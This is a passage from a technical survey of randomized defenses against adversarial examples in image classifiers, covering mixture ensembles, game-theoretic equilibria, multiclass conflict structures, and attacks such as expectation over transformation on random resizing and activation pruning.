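min over k of η_k/k ≤ AdvRisk(mixture) ≤ η_M

The lower limit describes the ideal case, in which a perturbation can fool only one of the k classifiers. The upper limit means that a random draw is never less robust than the worst member. Deterministic ensembles that average their members' scores don't have this guarantee.

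These results suggest that every member should be robust on its own, and Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a training method, BARRE, with that aim. The first network gets ordinary adversarial training. Each further network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on adversarial examples made against the whole current mixture, including itself. BARRE also recalculates the probability of drawing each network during training. The adversarial risk is a convex function of these probabilities, so a standard optimization method can find the best ones if the attack is strong enough.

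The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ARC with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In the middle column, the defender draws from networks that were adversarially trained separately, each from different random starting weights.

| Network | One network | Separately trained networks | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, mixtures of 5 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1, mixtures of 5 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
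| ResNet-18, mixtures of 4 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

Unlike BAT, these mixtures remained more robust than a single network under ARC. Most of the gain came from choosing at random among several robust networks, and BARRE's training added at most 1.6 points. The gains are small compared with what the theory permits. Five ResNet-20 networks, each as robust as the first, could reach 88% robust accuracy if no perturbation fooled more than one of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag attribute the shortfall to transfer, meaning that perturbations that fool one network often fool the others.

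MRBoost is a deterministic ensemble that runs all its networks on every image and averages their scores. With four networks each, BARRE and MRBoost reached 46.4% and 46.3% for ResNet-20, 49.4% each for MobileNetV1, and 52.1% and 52.2% for ResNet-18. In these experiments, drawing a network at random did not make the ensemble more robust than averaging did. BARRE needs only a quarter of the computation per image, because it runs one network instead of four, but it still has to store all four.

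## When a deterministic classifier does as well: unpenalized attackers, thresholds and three classes

Pinot and colleagues studied a game that penalizes the attacker for moving inputs. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, by Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, studies the ordinary attacker, who can move inputs anywhere within the budget without penalty.

### Equilibria when both players randomize

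In their example, inputs lie on a line and the attacker can move each one by up to 1. Half of the inputs belong to class −1 and lie at 0. The other half belong to class +1 and are split evenly between −1 and 1. The defender has two classifiers, f₁ and f₂. f₁ answers +1 to the left of −½, and f₂ answers +1 to the right of ½. Each answers −1 everywhere else.

Each classifier alone has an adversarial risk of 1. Against f₁, the attacker moves inputs from 0 to −1 and from −1 to 0, and f₁ misclassifies inputs at 1 without any attack. If the defender instead draws f₁ or f₂ with equal probability, the attacker still succeeds on every input of class +1 by moving it to 0, where both classifiers output −1. But the attacker can move an input at 0 only left or right, and either move fools only one classifier. The adversarial risk is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

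If the attacker always moved inputs from 0 to the right, the defender could switch to f₁ and cut the risk to ½. An attacker who chooses left or right by coin toss prevents this, because f₁, f₂ and every mixture of them then have a risk of ¾. Neither player gains by changing strategy, so the two coin tosses form a mixed Nash equilibrium.

Meunier and colleagues prove that something close to such an equilibrium always exists. They compare the same two orders of play as Pinot and colleagues, but with random strategies. Let V be the lowest adversarial risk for a defender who chooses a distribution over classifiers first, and let D be the highest risk an attacker can force by choosing a distribution over moves first. They show that the duality gap, V − D, is zero.

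The payoff is an average over the draws of the classifier and the moved input, so it is linear in each player's distribution. Both sets of distributions are convex, because tossing a coin between two random strategies gives another random strategy. The attacker's set is also compact, since every input stays within a fixed distance of where it started. If the loss is bounded and takes the higher value where it jumps, so that an input exactly on the boundary counts as an error, then minimax theorems, which go back to von Neumann's work on finite games, imply that the order of play doesn't matter. The classifiers can have any shape as long as their scores are continuous.

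The attacker always has a best strategy in this game. The defender may be able to get arbitrarily close to the value V but not reach it, so the general result concerns approximate equilibria. If the defender chooses from a finite list of classifiers, an exact equilibrium exists.

A zero gap doesn't imply that the defender needs to randomize. A defender who already knows the attack can reply with a single classifier, so D is the same whether or not the defender may randomize. The benefit of randomizing is therefore the best deterministic adversarial risk minus D. The theorem guarantees only that this difference isn't negative, though Xie and colleagues cite it as showing that randomized classifiers outperform deterministic ones.

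Randomizing doesn't help, for example, if the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters and the set of parameters is convex, because the average of the parameters then does at least as well as a random draw. But the 0/1 loss isn't convex, and Meunier and colleagues point to proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for it under attack.

In their own example, a classifier that always answers −1 has an adversarial risk of ½, lower than the mixture's ¾. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can move every input to 0, and half of the inputs belong to each class. The coin toss is the best strategy only if the defender is limited to f₁ and f₂.

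### Computing the mixture

For a list of L classifiers, the defender's problem is to find the best probabilities λ₁, …, λ_L. The adversarial risk is convex in these probabilities. Meunier and colleagues' basic algorithm starts from equal probabilities and repeats three steps:

1. Find the best attack on the current mixture.
2. Measure each classifier's error rate under that attack.
3. Lower each probability in proportion to the classifier's error rate, then adjust the results to the nearest valid set of probabilities.

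After T rounds with L classifiers, the 0/1 loss of the best mixture found so far is within 2√(L/T) of the optimum, plus a term for inaccurate attacks. By this bound, getting within one percentage point with ten classifiers takes 400,000 rounds. Each round also requires finding the best attack on a mixture, which is NP-hard.

A second algorithm avoids this search by replacing the maximum over perturbations with a soft maximum:

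α log( average of exp(loss/α) over random points within the budget )

This approaches the true maximum as α goes to zero. The approximation makes the problem smooth, so gradient methods solve it in far fewer rounds. But the bound on the sampling error contains the factor e^(1/α), which is about 22,000 for α = 0.1, so a close approximation may require a very large number of random points per image.

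The researchers tested the basic algorithm on points in a plane, with one class around the origin and the other in two clusters on either side. The defender could choose from ten random linear classifiers. The best mixture had a lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier once the budget exceeded 2. The comparison did not include a defender who could use a curved boundary.

For CIFAR-10, they alternately trained the networks on attacks against the whole mixture and updated the mixture's probabilities. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, mixtures were more than one percentage point more accurate under attack than one adversarially trained network, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. The attack was a strong gradient method adapted to mixtures, but it predates ARC, so a lead of one point is weak evidence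 that mixtures are more robust.

This procedure for neural networks is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Xie and colleagues designed an algorithm with a stronger theoretical basis, Fully Randomized Adversarial Training (FRAT). It keeps a fixed number of networks and, in each round, updates both their weights and the probabilities of drawing them. It first updates each network's weights with a gradient step on the current adversarial examples. It then multiplies each network's probability by exp(−η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one, which favors networks with a lower loss.

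FRAT's attacker also randomizes. It samples perturbations with probability proportional to exp(average loss/β), so more harmful ones are more likely, and β controls how strongly it favors them. It samples using PGD with Gaussian noise added to each step. The average covers the defender's past and current mixtures, which keeps the attacker and defender from cycling through strategies in response to each other.

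Xie and colleagues prove that an idealized version, with continuous time and an unlimited number of networks, approaches a mixed equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, where T is the elapsed time. The proof doesn't cover a handful of networks updated in finite steps.

### One random threshold instead of a random label

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved in 2023 that, with two classes, a deterministic classifier can always do as well as a randomized one. They did this by rewriting the random answer as a random threshold.

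Let p(x) be the probability that the randomized classifier outputs +1 at x. Let u be a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and let h_u be the deterministic classifier that outputs +1 where p(x) is greater than u. Since u is less than p(x) with probability p(x), drawing u and using h_u gives the same label distribution as the randomized classifier at every input.

Now consider an attack on an input of class +1. Against the randomized classifier, the attacker looks for the x′ within the budget where p is lowest. If that lowest value is 0.7, the error probability is 0.3. Against h_u, the attacker wins if p(x′) ≤ u somewhere within the budget, which is true when u is at least 0.7. That also has a probability of 0.3. (If p approaches its lowest value without reaching it, the two conditions can differ only at a single u, which has probability zero.) For an input of class −1, the attacker looks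 for the highest p, and the same argument applies. Averaging over all inputs gives

AdvRisk(p) = ∫₀¹ AdvRisk(h_u) du

An average can't be lower than every value in it, so at least one h_u has an adversarial risk no higher than the randomized classifier's.

The argument works because the same x′ is the worst case for every threshold. Lowering p as far as possible fools every h_u that the attacker can fool at that input. The defender therefore gains nothing by hiding u from the attacker.

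In an example with four equally likely inputs, the attacker can stay within the budget and lower p to 0.8 and 0.4 for the two inputs of class +1 and raise it to 0.3 and 0.6 for the two of class −1. The randomized classifier's adversarial risk is then (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.6)/4 = 42.5%.

| Threshold u | Inputs on which the attacker wins | Adversarial risk of h_u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | both of class −1 | 50% |
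| 0.3 to 0.4 | one of class −1 | 25% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | one of each class | 50% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | one of class +1 | 25% |
| 0.8 to 1 | both of class +1 | 50% |

The risks in the table average 42.5% when weighted by the width of each interval, and the best thresholds give a risk of 25%. The majority vote, which is the smoothed classifier when the randomness is Gaussian noise, has u = ½ and a risk of 50%, so it does worse than the random draw here.

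Replacing a randomized classifier with the majority vote of its members can at most double the adversarial risk. To make the vote wrong, the attacker must raise the randomized classifier's error probability to at least one half, so each input where the vote fails adds at least half an error to the randomized classifier's expected total. *Responsible AI (RAI) Games and Ensembles* (2023) uses a similar bound for two classes in a related problem. Its final goal is a deterministic ensemble, but it trains a randomized one because the randomized ensemble's risk limits the deterministic ensemble's risk.

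Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also describe the deterministic counterparts of common defenses. For a mixture, p(x) is the total probability of the members that output +1, so h_u is a weighted vote with an adjustable threshold. In the example with f₁ and f₂, p is 0 between −½ and ½ and ½ outside that interval. For u below ½, h_u outputs +1 whenever f₁ or f₂ does and has an adversarial risk of 1. For larger u, h_u is the constant classifier −1, which has a lower risk of ½. The mixture's risk is the average of the two, ¾.

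If Boosted Adversarial Training used its 80-to-20 mixture on a two-class problem, this procedure would produce only three deterministic classifiers: h₁, a rule that outputs +1 if either network does, and a rule that outputs +1 only if both do. At least one of the three would be as robust as the mixture.

When Gaussian noise is added to a linear classifier's input, the different thresholds give parallel boundaries, so the noise shifts the boundary at random. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes, noise with σ = 0.5 raises the adversarial risk from 30.9% to 32.7%, because it sometimes replaces the best boundary with a worse one.

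### Pairs of inputs that no classifier can get right

Optimal transport is the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution of mass to another. Bhagoji and colleagues, and then Pydi and Jog, used it to find lower bounds on the adversarial risk of every deterministic classifier, according to Meunier and colleagues. These bounds explain from the attacker's side why randomness doesn't help with two classes.

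Suppose an input of class +1 and an input of class −1 lie no more than 2ε apart. The attacker can move both to the midpoint. If the classifier outputs +1 there with probability p, it errs on the first input with probability 1 − p and on the second with probability p. These probabilities sum to 1 for any p, so randomizing only changes how the error is divided between the two inputs.

The attacker gets the strongest bound by pairing as much probability mass as possible between the two classes, without using any of it twice. This is a transport problem in which the goal is to minimize the mass moved farther than 2ε. The adversarial risk is at least the amount of +1 mass that the attacker can pair. In the example with f₁ and f₂, the attacker can pair all the mass at 0 with the mass at −1 and 1, so no classifier has a risk below ½.

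For finitely many inputs, a deterministic classifier can always reach the bound. By the weighted form of Kőnig's theorem from graph theory, the largest total weight of such pairs equals the smallest total weight of a set of inputs that includes at least one from every conflicting pair. The defender accepts errors on the inputs in that smallest set. No two of the remaining inputs conflict, so a deterministic classifier can label all of them correctly under attack.

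For general distributions, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2025) note that Pydi and Jog's results, combined with the zero duality gap, again leave no advantage for randomized classifiers. Together, the two theorems imply that a randomized defender can get arbitrarily close to D, and that with two classes a deterministic defender can too.

Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, write a deterministic classifier's adversarial risk as its clean risk plus the share of correctly labeled inputs within ε of its boundary. The second term acts as a penalty on the boundary's length. They cite a proof that a best deterministic classifier exists if perturbations must be strictly shorter than ε. Under suitable conditions, its boundary approaches that of the best classifier for clean inputs as ε shrinks.

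### A defender with few classifiers to choose from

The threshold theorem compares a randomized classifier with deterministic ones that the defender may not have. Suppose f₁ misclassifies a small region just to the left of every input, f₂ misclassifies one just to the right, and both are otherwise correct. As in matching pennies, each classifier alone has an adversarial risk of 1, and their even mixture has a risk of ½.

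If the two classes are equally common, thresholds don't improve on this. A rule that answers +1 if either classifier does is right on every attacked input of class +1 and wrong on every attacked input of class −1. A rule that answers +1 only if both do has the opposite result, so both rules have a risk of ½. If inputs of different classes lie more than 2ε apart, a classifier without the pockets has a risk of zero, so the mixture is useful only to a defender who can't find that classifier.

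Defenders who use neural networks are in a similar position, because training finds only some of the functions a network could represent. A weighted vote removes the need for randomness in theory, but as with MRBoost, the defender must run every member.

Averaging the members' scores differs from counting their votes. Dbouk and Shanbhag construct two linear classifiers whose average is less robust than either one. Even without an attack, large scores on the wrong side can make the average worse than both members. Suppose two inputs belong to class +1. One classifier gives them scores of 1 and −3, and the other gives them −3 and 1. Each classifier is right about one input, but the average score is −1 for both, so the average is wrong about both. A rule that answers +1 if either classifier does is right about both.

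### Attacks that are not worth their cost

The threshold argument also fails when the attacker pays a penalty λ for each input it moves. For an input that the defender labels correctly without an attack, let g be the highest error probability that a move can cause. The attacker's gain is then

max(0, g − λ)

because an attacker who expects a loss leaves the input alone. This function is convex in g, so the gain at an average g is never larger than the average of the gains. Suppose g = 0.5 and λ = 0.6. The randomized classifier isn't worth attacking, and the gain is zero. Half of the threshold classifiers resist the attack completely, and the other half always fail, which gives the attacker a gain of 0.4. The average over thresholds is 0.2.

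A small example shows that every deterministic classifier can be worse than a randomized one, which convexity alone doesn't prove. An input of class +1 is at 0, an equally likely input of class −1 is at 1.5, and the attacker has a budget of 1. The attacker can move either input to 0.75. A deterministic classifier must give one label there, so it can be made to misclassify at least one of the two inputs, and the attacker's expected gain is at least (1 − λ)/2. The randomized classifier answers +1 below 0.5 and −1 above 1, and tosses a coin in between. The attacker's expected gain against it is max(0, ½ − λ).

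With a penalty of λ = 0.6, the gain is 0.2 against the best deterministic classifier and zero against the randomized one, which makes no errors because nobody attacks it. The randomized classifier's advantage is λ/2 for penalties up to ½ and (1 − λ)/2 for larger ones, so it peaks at ¼ when λ = ½. Without a penalty the advantage disappears, which is why the theorem by Pinot and colleagues and the threshold theorem don't contradict each other.

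Research on strategic classification also studies costly changes to inputs, but there an institution such as a bank or university publishes its classifier, and applicants alter their features to obtain a positive decision. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) let the institution publish a distribution over classifiers and draw a new one for each applicant. Applicants know the distribution but not the draw, and they weigh the expected benefit of a change against its cost.

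Geary and Gouk state that randomizing strictly lowers the error rate when the best deterministic classifier makes errors and there are at least two equally good classifiers for which no single response by applicants is best against both. In their proof, the institution picks one of these two classifiers by coin toss. Some applicants can then prepare for only one of them, or decide that preparing isn't worthwhile.

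This is the same deterrent effect as in the penalized game, but applicants want a positive decision whether or not it is an error. Suppose an institution has two tests, and an applicant's payoff is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Preparing for one test takes effort equivalent to 1.5 on the same scale and guarantees a pass on that test only. Nobody can prepare for both, and nobody passes without preparing. If the institution announces which test it will use, preparing raises an applicant's payoff by 2, which exceeds the effort of 1.5, so everyone prepares and passes. If it picks the test by coin toss, preparing raises the expected payoff by only 1, so nobody prepares and everyone fails.

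If 70% of applicants are unqualified, the coin toss lowers the error rate from 70% to 30%. If 70% are qualified, it raises the error rate from 30% to 70%, and no uneven draw does better than a single test. Geary and Gouk's conditions also hold in this second case, so they aren't sufficient as stated. Their proof treats the applicants' best response as the one that causes the most errors. That is true of an attacker who wants errors, but not of qualified applicants, whose preparation helps the institution accept them. Their weaker claim, that the best randomized classifier is never worse than the best deterministic one, holds because the institution can always put all the probability on one classifier.

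### Three classes on a triangle

With three classes, randomness can help even when the attacker is unpenalized and the defender may choose any deterministic classifier. In one example, three equally likely inputs, one from each class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1.9, and the ℓ2 budget is 1.

The attacker can move any two of the inputs to the midpoint between them, which is 0.95 from each. A deterministic classifier gives one label there, so it can protect at most one input of each pair. It can therefore protect at most one of the three inputs, and its adversarial risk is at least 2/3.

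A randomized classifier can toss a coin between two labels at any point the attacker can reach from both of their inputs. No point is within reach of all three inputs, because even the center of the triangle is 1.9/√3, or about 1.10, from each corner. So each input still gets the right label with probability ½, and the adversarial risk is ½. No classifier can do better, because the probabilities of a pair's two labels can't add up to more than one at the midpoint.

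When the sides are 1.6, the center is only 0.92 from each corner, so the attacker moves all three inputs there. The probabilities of the three labels at that point add up to one, so no classifier has a risk below 2/3.

| Side of the triangle | Inputs the attacker can move to one point | Best deterministic risk | Best randomized risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.73 | all three | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1.73 to 2 | any two | 2/3 | 1/2 |
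| Above 2 | only one | 0 | 0 |

One can still try to replace the randomized classifier with a random threshold. With the classes numbered and u drawn between 0 and 1, the rule outputs class 1 if u is below p₁, class 2 if u is between p₁ and p₁ + p₂, and class 3 otherwise. At the midpoint between classes 1 and 2, it outputs 1 for u below ½ and 2 for larger u, and at the midpoint between classes 2 and 3, it outputs 2 and 3 for the same ranges of u.

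An attacker moving the class 2 input must therefore choose the first midpoint if u is small and the second if u is large. No single perturbation is worst for every threshold, so hiding u now helps the defender. An attacker who knows u always wins on this input, while one who doesn't wins half the time. Since the input has a weight of 1/3, the defender gains 1/6, which is the difference between 2/3 and 1/2.

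### Conflicts among many inputs

In a 2025 paper, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues confirm these values and extend them to any finite set of inputs. They draw a graph in which each input is a node, and a line connects two inputs of different classes if the attacker can move both to the same point. They also record every larger group of inputs from different classes that the attacker can move to the same point.

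A deterministic classifier can protect at most one input from each of these groups, so finding the largest total weight it can protect is a set packing problem. A randomized classifier can protect each input i partially, by giving the right answer with probability qᵢ, as long as the qᵢ in every group add up to at most one. Maximizing the protected weight is then a fractional set packing problem. The benefit of randomness is the difference between the two maximum weights.

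For the triangle, the deterministic classifier protects one input, while the randomized one protects each input with probability ½. If the inputs have unequal weights, the benefit of randomizing is ½ minus the largest weight, so it disappears once one class has half the total weight. The researchers also extend the triangle to K classes, placed so that an attacker can move any two inputs to the same point, but never three. With equal weights, the best deterministic risk is 1 − 1/K and the best randomized risk is ½. For ten classes, that is 90% compared with 50%.

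Another arrangement is a ring of five equally likely inputs in which each conflicts only with its two neighbors. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of them, for a risk of 3/5, while a randomized one can protect each with probability ½, for a risk of ½. Three classes are enough for this ring because inputs that aren't neighbors can share a class.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that randomness can help only if the graph contains at least one of two structures. The first is a group of inputs that all conflict in pairs but can't all be moved to the same point, as in the triangle. The second is a ring with an odd number of inputs, at least five, and no other conflicts among them, or the same ring with conflicts and non-conflicts swapped. With two classes, every ring alternates between the classes and has an even number of inputs, so neither structure can occur. This is another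 proof that a deterministic classifier does as well when there are two classes.

These structures are necessary for randomness to help but not sufficient, because the benefit also depends on the weights. Checking for them takes a reasonable amount of computation. But deciding whether the benefit exceeds a given size is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no fast way to do it.

The triangle cannot arise with an ℓ∞ budget, because the inputs within the attacker's reach then form boxes with parallel sides, and if every two of these boxes overlap, they all share a point. Odd rings are still possible, and with enough classes and dimensions they can bring the benefit arbitrarily close to ½ here too.

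The 2025 paper credits *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) with a detailed study of the triangle. The transport problem in that study can match groups with at most one input from each class, rather than only pairs. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends this approach to other losses, including cross-entropy. Cross-entropy scores the probabilities themselves, so a deterministic network that outputs probabilities can benefit from splitting probability between labels without drawing one at random.

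It can be hard to tell from data whether randomness helps, because the best attainable risk can jump when inputs move very slightly. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example in which the attacker has exactly enough reach to bring three classes together at one point, and the best risk is 2/3. If one class moves even slightly out of reach of the others, the best risk falls to 1/3. The best classifiers also don't converge to the original one as the shift shrinks, because at the meeting point the original problem requires a probability of 1/3 for each class, while every shifted version requires zero for the class that moved.

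Ordinary photographs probably contain few of these conflicts at the usual budgets. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness steps, two images conflict only if none of their pixel values differ by more than 16 steps, and photographs of different objects rarely match that closely. Some deterministic classifier should then have an adversarial risk near zero on such images. Mixtures of networks gain a few points on CIFAR-10, more likely because of the limits of the trained networks than because of the geometry of three or more classes.

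## Random resizing and pruning: does randomness only obstruct the attacker's search?

Random resizing and stochastic activation pruning are among the earliest defenses to make new random choices for every prediction. Both work on a trained network without retraining it, so any gain must come from the randomness at prediction time. This makes them good tests of the obstruction account, which holds that all the harmful perturbations still exist and randomness only makes them harder to find.

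### Resizing and padding an image at random

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), who are not the group that designed FRAT, put two random steps in front of an ImageNet classifier in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. The first enlarges the 299 × 299 image to a random width r between 299 and 330 pixels. The second places the image at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. An image of width r has (332 − r)² possible positions, which adds up to 12,528 patterns over all widths.

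Their explanation is that an attack with many gradient steps fits its perturbation closely to one network, so slightly changing the image's scale or position destroys the perturbation's structure. The attacker can't prepare for the change because the defender chooses it afterwards.

The tests used only images that the networks classify correctly, so accuracy without attack or defense was 100%. Randomization lowered it to 97.3% for Inception-v3, a standard network. Under a Carlini-Wagner attack on the plain network, accuracy was 0% without the defense and 96.9% with it. When the attacker optimized against 21 patterns at once, accuracy with the defense was still 62.9%. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the method came second of 107 teams in the contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). The adversarially trained network alone would have come 56th.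 Some of that improvement may come from averaging, since the entry averaged its predictions over 30 patterns per image.

The Carlini-Wagner results make the defense look stronger than it is. This attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so it stops just past the decision boundary, where a small change to the image can easily undo it. The fast gradient sign method instead uses its whole perturbation budget in one step. With a budget of 10 brightness levels and the same 21 patterns, it reduced the defended network's accuracy to 32.8%. The unprotected network's accuracy was 33.0% under the same kind of attack, so the random patterns did not help here.

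Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns computationally impossible.

### Pruning activations at random

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, randomize the inside of the network. In each layer, they draw units at random, with replacement, and give each unit j a probability proportional to the size of its activation:

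pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hₖ|

The defender sets any unit not picked in r draws to zero and divides each of the others by 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, the probability of keeping it, so that each unit's average value stays the same. For example, if a layer has activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the defender makes four draws, the largest unit is kept 87% of the time and the smallest 34%. When the smallest is kept, its value rises from 1 to 2.9.

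The paper justifies this with game theory. The attacker and defender play a zero-sum game, the best strategies in such games are generally mixed, and random pruning is a mixed strategy. But Dhillon and colleagues never solve the game. They take the pruning probabilities from the activations and give no reason to think these are close to an equilibrium. A mixed strategy can still be a bad one. In matching pennies, for example, a player who randomizes but shows heads 99% of the time loses almost every round to an opponent who knows this.

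They also tried dropout and random noise on the weights or activations of the same network. None of these made it more robust, and the paper leaves open why pruning should be different.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an iterative attack, with the number of draws per layer equal to its number of units.

| ℓ∞ budget in brightness steps | Unpruned network | Pruned network, attack averages 10 random prunings | Pruned network, attack made on the unpruned network |
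|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

An attacker who ignored the pruning did more damage than one who took it into account. At a budget of 4, accuracy was 50.8% against the first attacker and 76.7% against the second. Accuracy under the worst attack is therefore at most 50.8%, and at least about 26 points of the 76.7% came from the second attack's failure. Dhillon and colleagues acknowledge that gradients through the pruned network are noisier and take more computation.

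### Accuracy after averaging over the randomness

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning their design denied the attacker useful gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. The attack on random resizing and pruning was expectation over transformation (EOT), with fresh random draws at every step.

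| Defense | Lowest accuracy in the comparable original test | Accuracy under EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% (ℓ∞ budget 0.039) | 0.0% (budget 0.031) |
| Activation pruning, CIFAR-10 | 50.8% (budget 0.016) | 9% (budget 0.015), 0% (budget 0.031) |

Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on random resizing as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten tries. A perturbation that fooled 90% of the patterns would pass this test only 35% of the time. Since every attack passed, a typical perturbation must fool nearly all of the 12,528 patterns. Changing the scale or position therefore doesn't destroy a perturbation made with such changes in mind. The matching penny gap is also close to zero, so the defender gains almost nothing by keeping the choice of pattern secret.

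The pruning result has a less tidy explanation. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws per step, which is also what Dhillon and colleagues had done in the iterative attack that left 76.7%. Averaging can't account for the difference between them. The later attack took at least 100 steps instead of 4, and it repaired a numerical fault: the pruning rule divides by numbers close to zero for units that rarely survive, which makes the gradients explode. The networks may have differed too. Some of the apparent robustness thus came from bad arithmetic and a short search. (Athalye and colleagues criticize the original evaluation for using only single-step attacks, but the March 2018 version of the pruning paper includes the iterative one.)

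### Why a single draw misleads the attacker

The gradient from one random draw shows how to fool the network under that draw, but the defender will use another one. To fool the next draw, the attacker needs the gradient of the average loss, which equals the average of the gradients:

∇E[L(t(x))] = E[∇L(t(x))]

Here t is the random transformation. Suppose each draw's gradient consists of the average gradient plus a random deviation that is s times as long and roughly at right angles to it. With k independent draws, the deviation shrinks by a factor of √k, and the cosine of the angle between the attacker's estimate and the true direction is about

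1/√(1 + s²/k)

For s = 3, this cosine is 0.32 with one draw, 0.73 with ten and 0.96 with a hundred. A step of a given ℓ2 length raises the average loss in proportion to the cosine, so an attacker who uses one draw gets about a third of the possible increase.

An attacker doesn't have to go through all 12,528 possible patterns, because the formula doesn't contain that number. But if the attacker uses the same 21 patterns at every step, the perturbation fits those patterns and fails on others, much as a network can memorize its training images. Drawing a new random set at each step prevents this.

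An attack that takes many small steps also averages out some of the randomness, because the deviations of successive draws partly cancel. This may be why Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), found that most such defenses lack enough randomness to withstand even ordinary projected gradient descent. Their tests included random rescaling and activation pruning.

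Averaging can miss the weak spots of a mixture of classifiers, and Liu and Wei (2025) report in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that it doesn't remove the obstruction to the attacker's search when a diffusion model cleans the image.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradients do better than attacks with it.
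- An unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy down to zero.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.

Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. He et al., for example, cited similar checks in support of Parametric Noise Injection. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the list doesn't cover every case, so a defense can pass all five checks even if its robustness comes from obstructing the attacker's search.

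The bound for Gaussian pre-processing depends on the overlap between the noisy copies of an image and those of its perturbed version. Random resizing produces almost no overlap, because it turns the image into one of 12,528 versions and the perturbed image into one of 12,528 others. The total variation distance between the two distributions is practically 1, so the continuity account gives no guarantee. Pinot and colleagues mention resizing and pruning among the defenses that lacked a theory, but their theorem covers only noise that the defender adds to the values in a layer.

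The remaining obstacle for the attacker is computing time. Computing one gradient for 512 images through the pruned network took Dhillon and colleagues about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors, so averaging over 1,000 draws took about six hours. Athalye and colleagues don't count this extra time as robustness. They consider two defenses equally robust if both fail equally often, even if an attack takes ten seconds against one and one second against the other. This follows from the definition of adversarial risk, which puts no limit on the attacker's computing time.

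### Invariance to the randomness

A randomized defense lowers accuracy on clean images if the network fails to recognize them under some of the random transformations. Training the network on randomly transformed images until its answers no longer depend on the transformation can fix this, but Gao and colleagues find that it also weakens the defense.

In the extreme case, the network f gives the same output for every transformed version of any image. Then f(t(x′)) = f(x′) for every transformation t of a perturbed image x′, so a perturbation that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one. The defense works only to the extent that the network's output varies across transformed versions of the perturbed image.

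Results in the original papers fit this trade-off. Xie and colleagues also tried random changes to brightness, saturation, hue and contrast, which the networks had already seen in training. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack on plain Inception-v3, accuracy was 34.5% with random brightness changes and 96.9% with random resizing and padding. The brightness changes may have disturbed the perturbation less, but learned invariance would also produce this gap. Dhillon and colleagues trained networks with dropout and kept it on at prediction, which gave no extra robustness. They suspect that training with dropout makes all the random versions of the network compute similar functions.

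In randomized smoothing, by contrast, invariance to the noise strengthens the defense, because noisy copies of the clean image overlap with noisy copies of the perturbed one. Recognizing an image at several sizes doesn't protect the classifier in this way, because the attacker's perturbation isn't a change of size.

### Attackers who can try again

Drawing new random numbers for each try can even help an attacker who needs only one success. An input that fools a defense 10% of the time succeeds at least once in 20 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. If the defender had drawn the random numbers once and kept them, the same input would succeed either every time or never, so the attacker's chance would still be 10% after 20 tries.

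Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They prove that, averaged over inputs, a randomized classifier's chance of answering correctly every time can't exceed the accuracy of the frozen version. The attacker needs only the classifier's final answers, not gradients or scores.

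In this comparison, the attacker keeps submitting the same input. Against the frozen version, an attacker could submit 20 different perturbations, and each would be another chance to succeed, though not an independent one. The advantage of freezing is probably smaller than in these figures.

Voting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even if a vote is wrong only 2% of the time, an attacker with 20 tries has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Lucas and colleagues tested randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 with votes over 100 copies. The smoothed model's accuracy fell below that of the frozen version as the number of tries grew.

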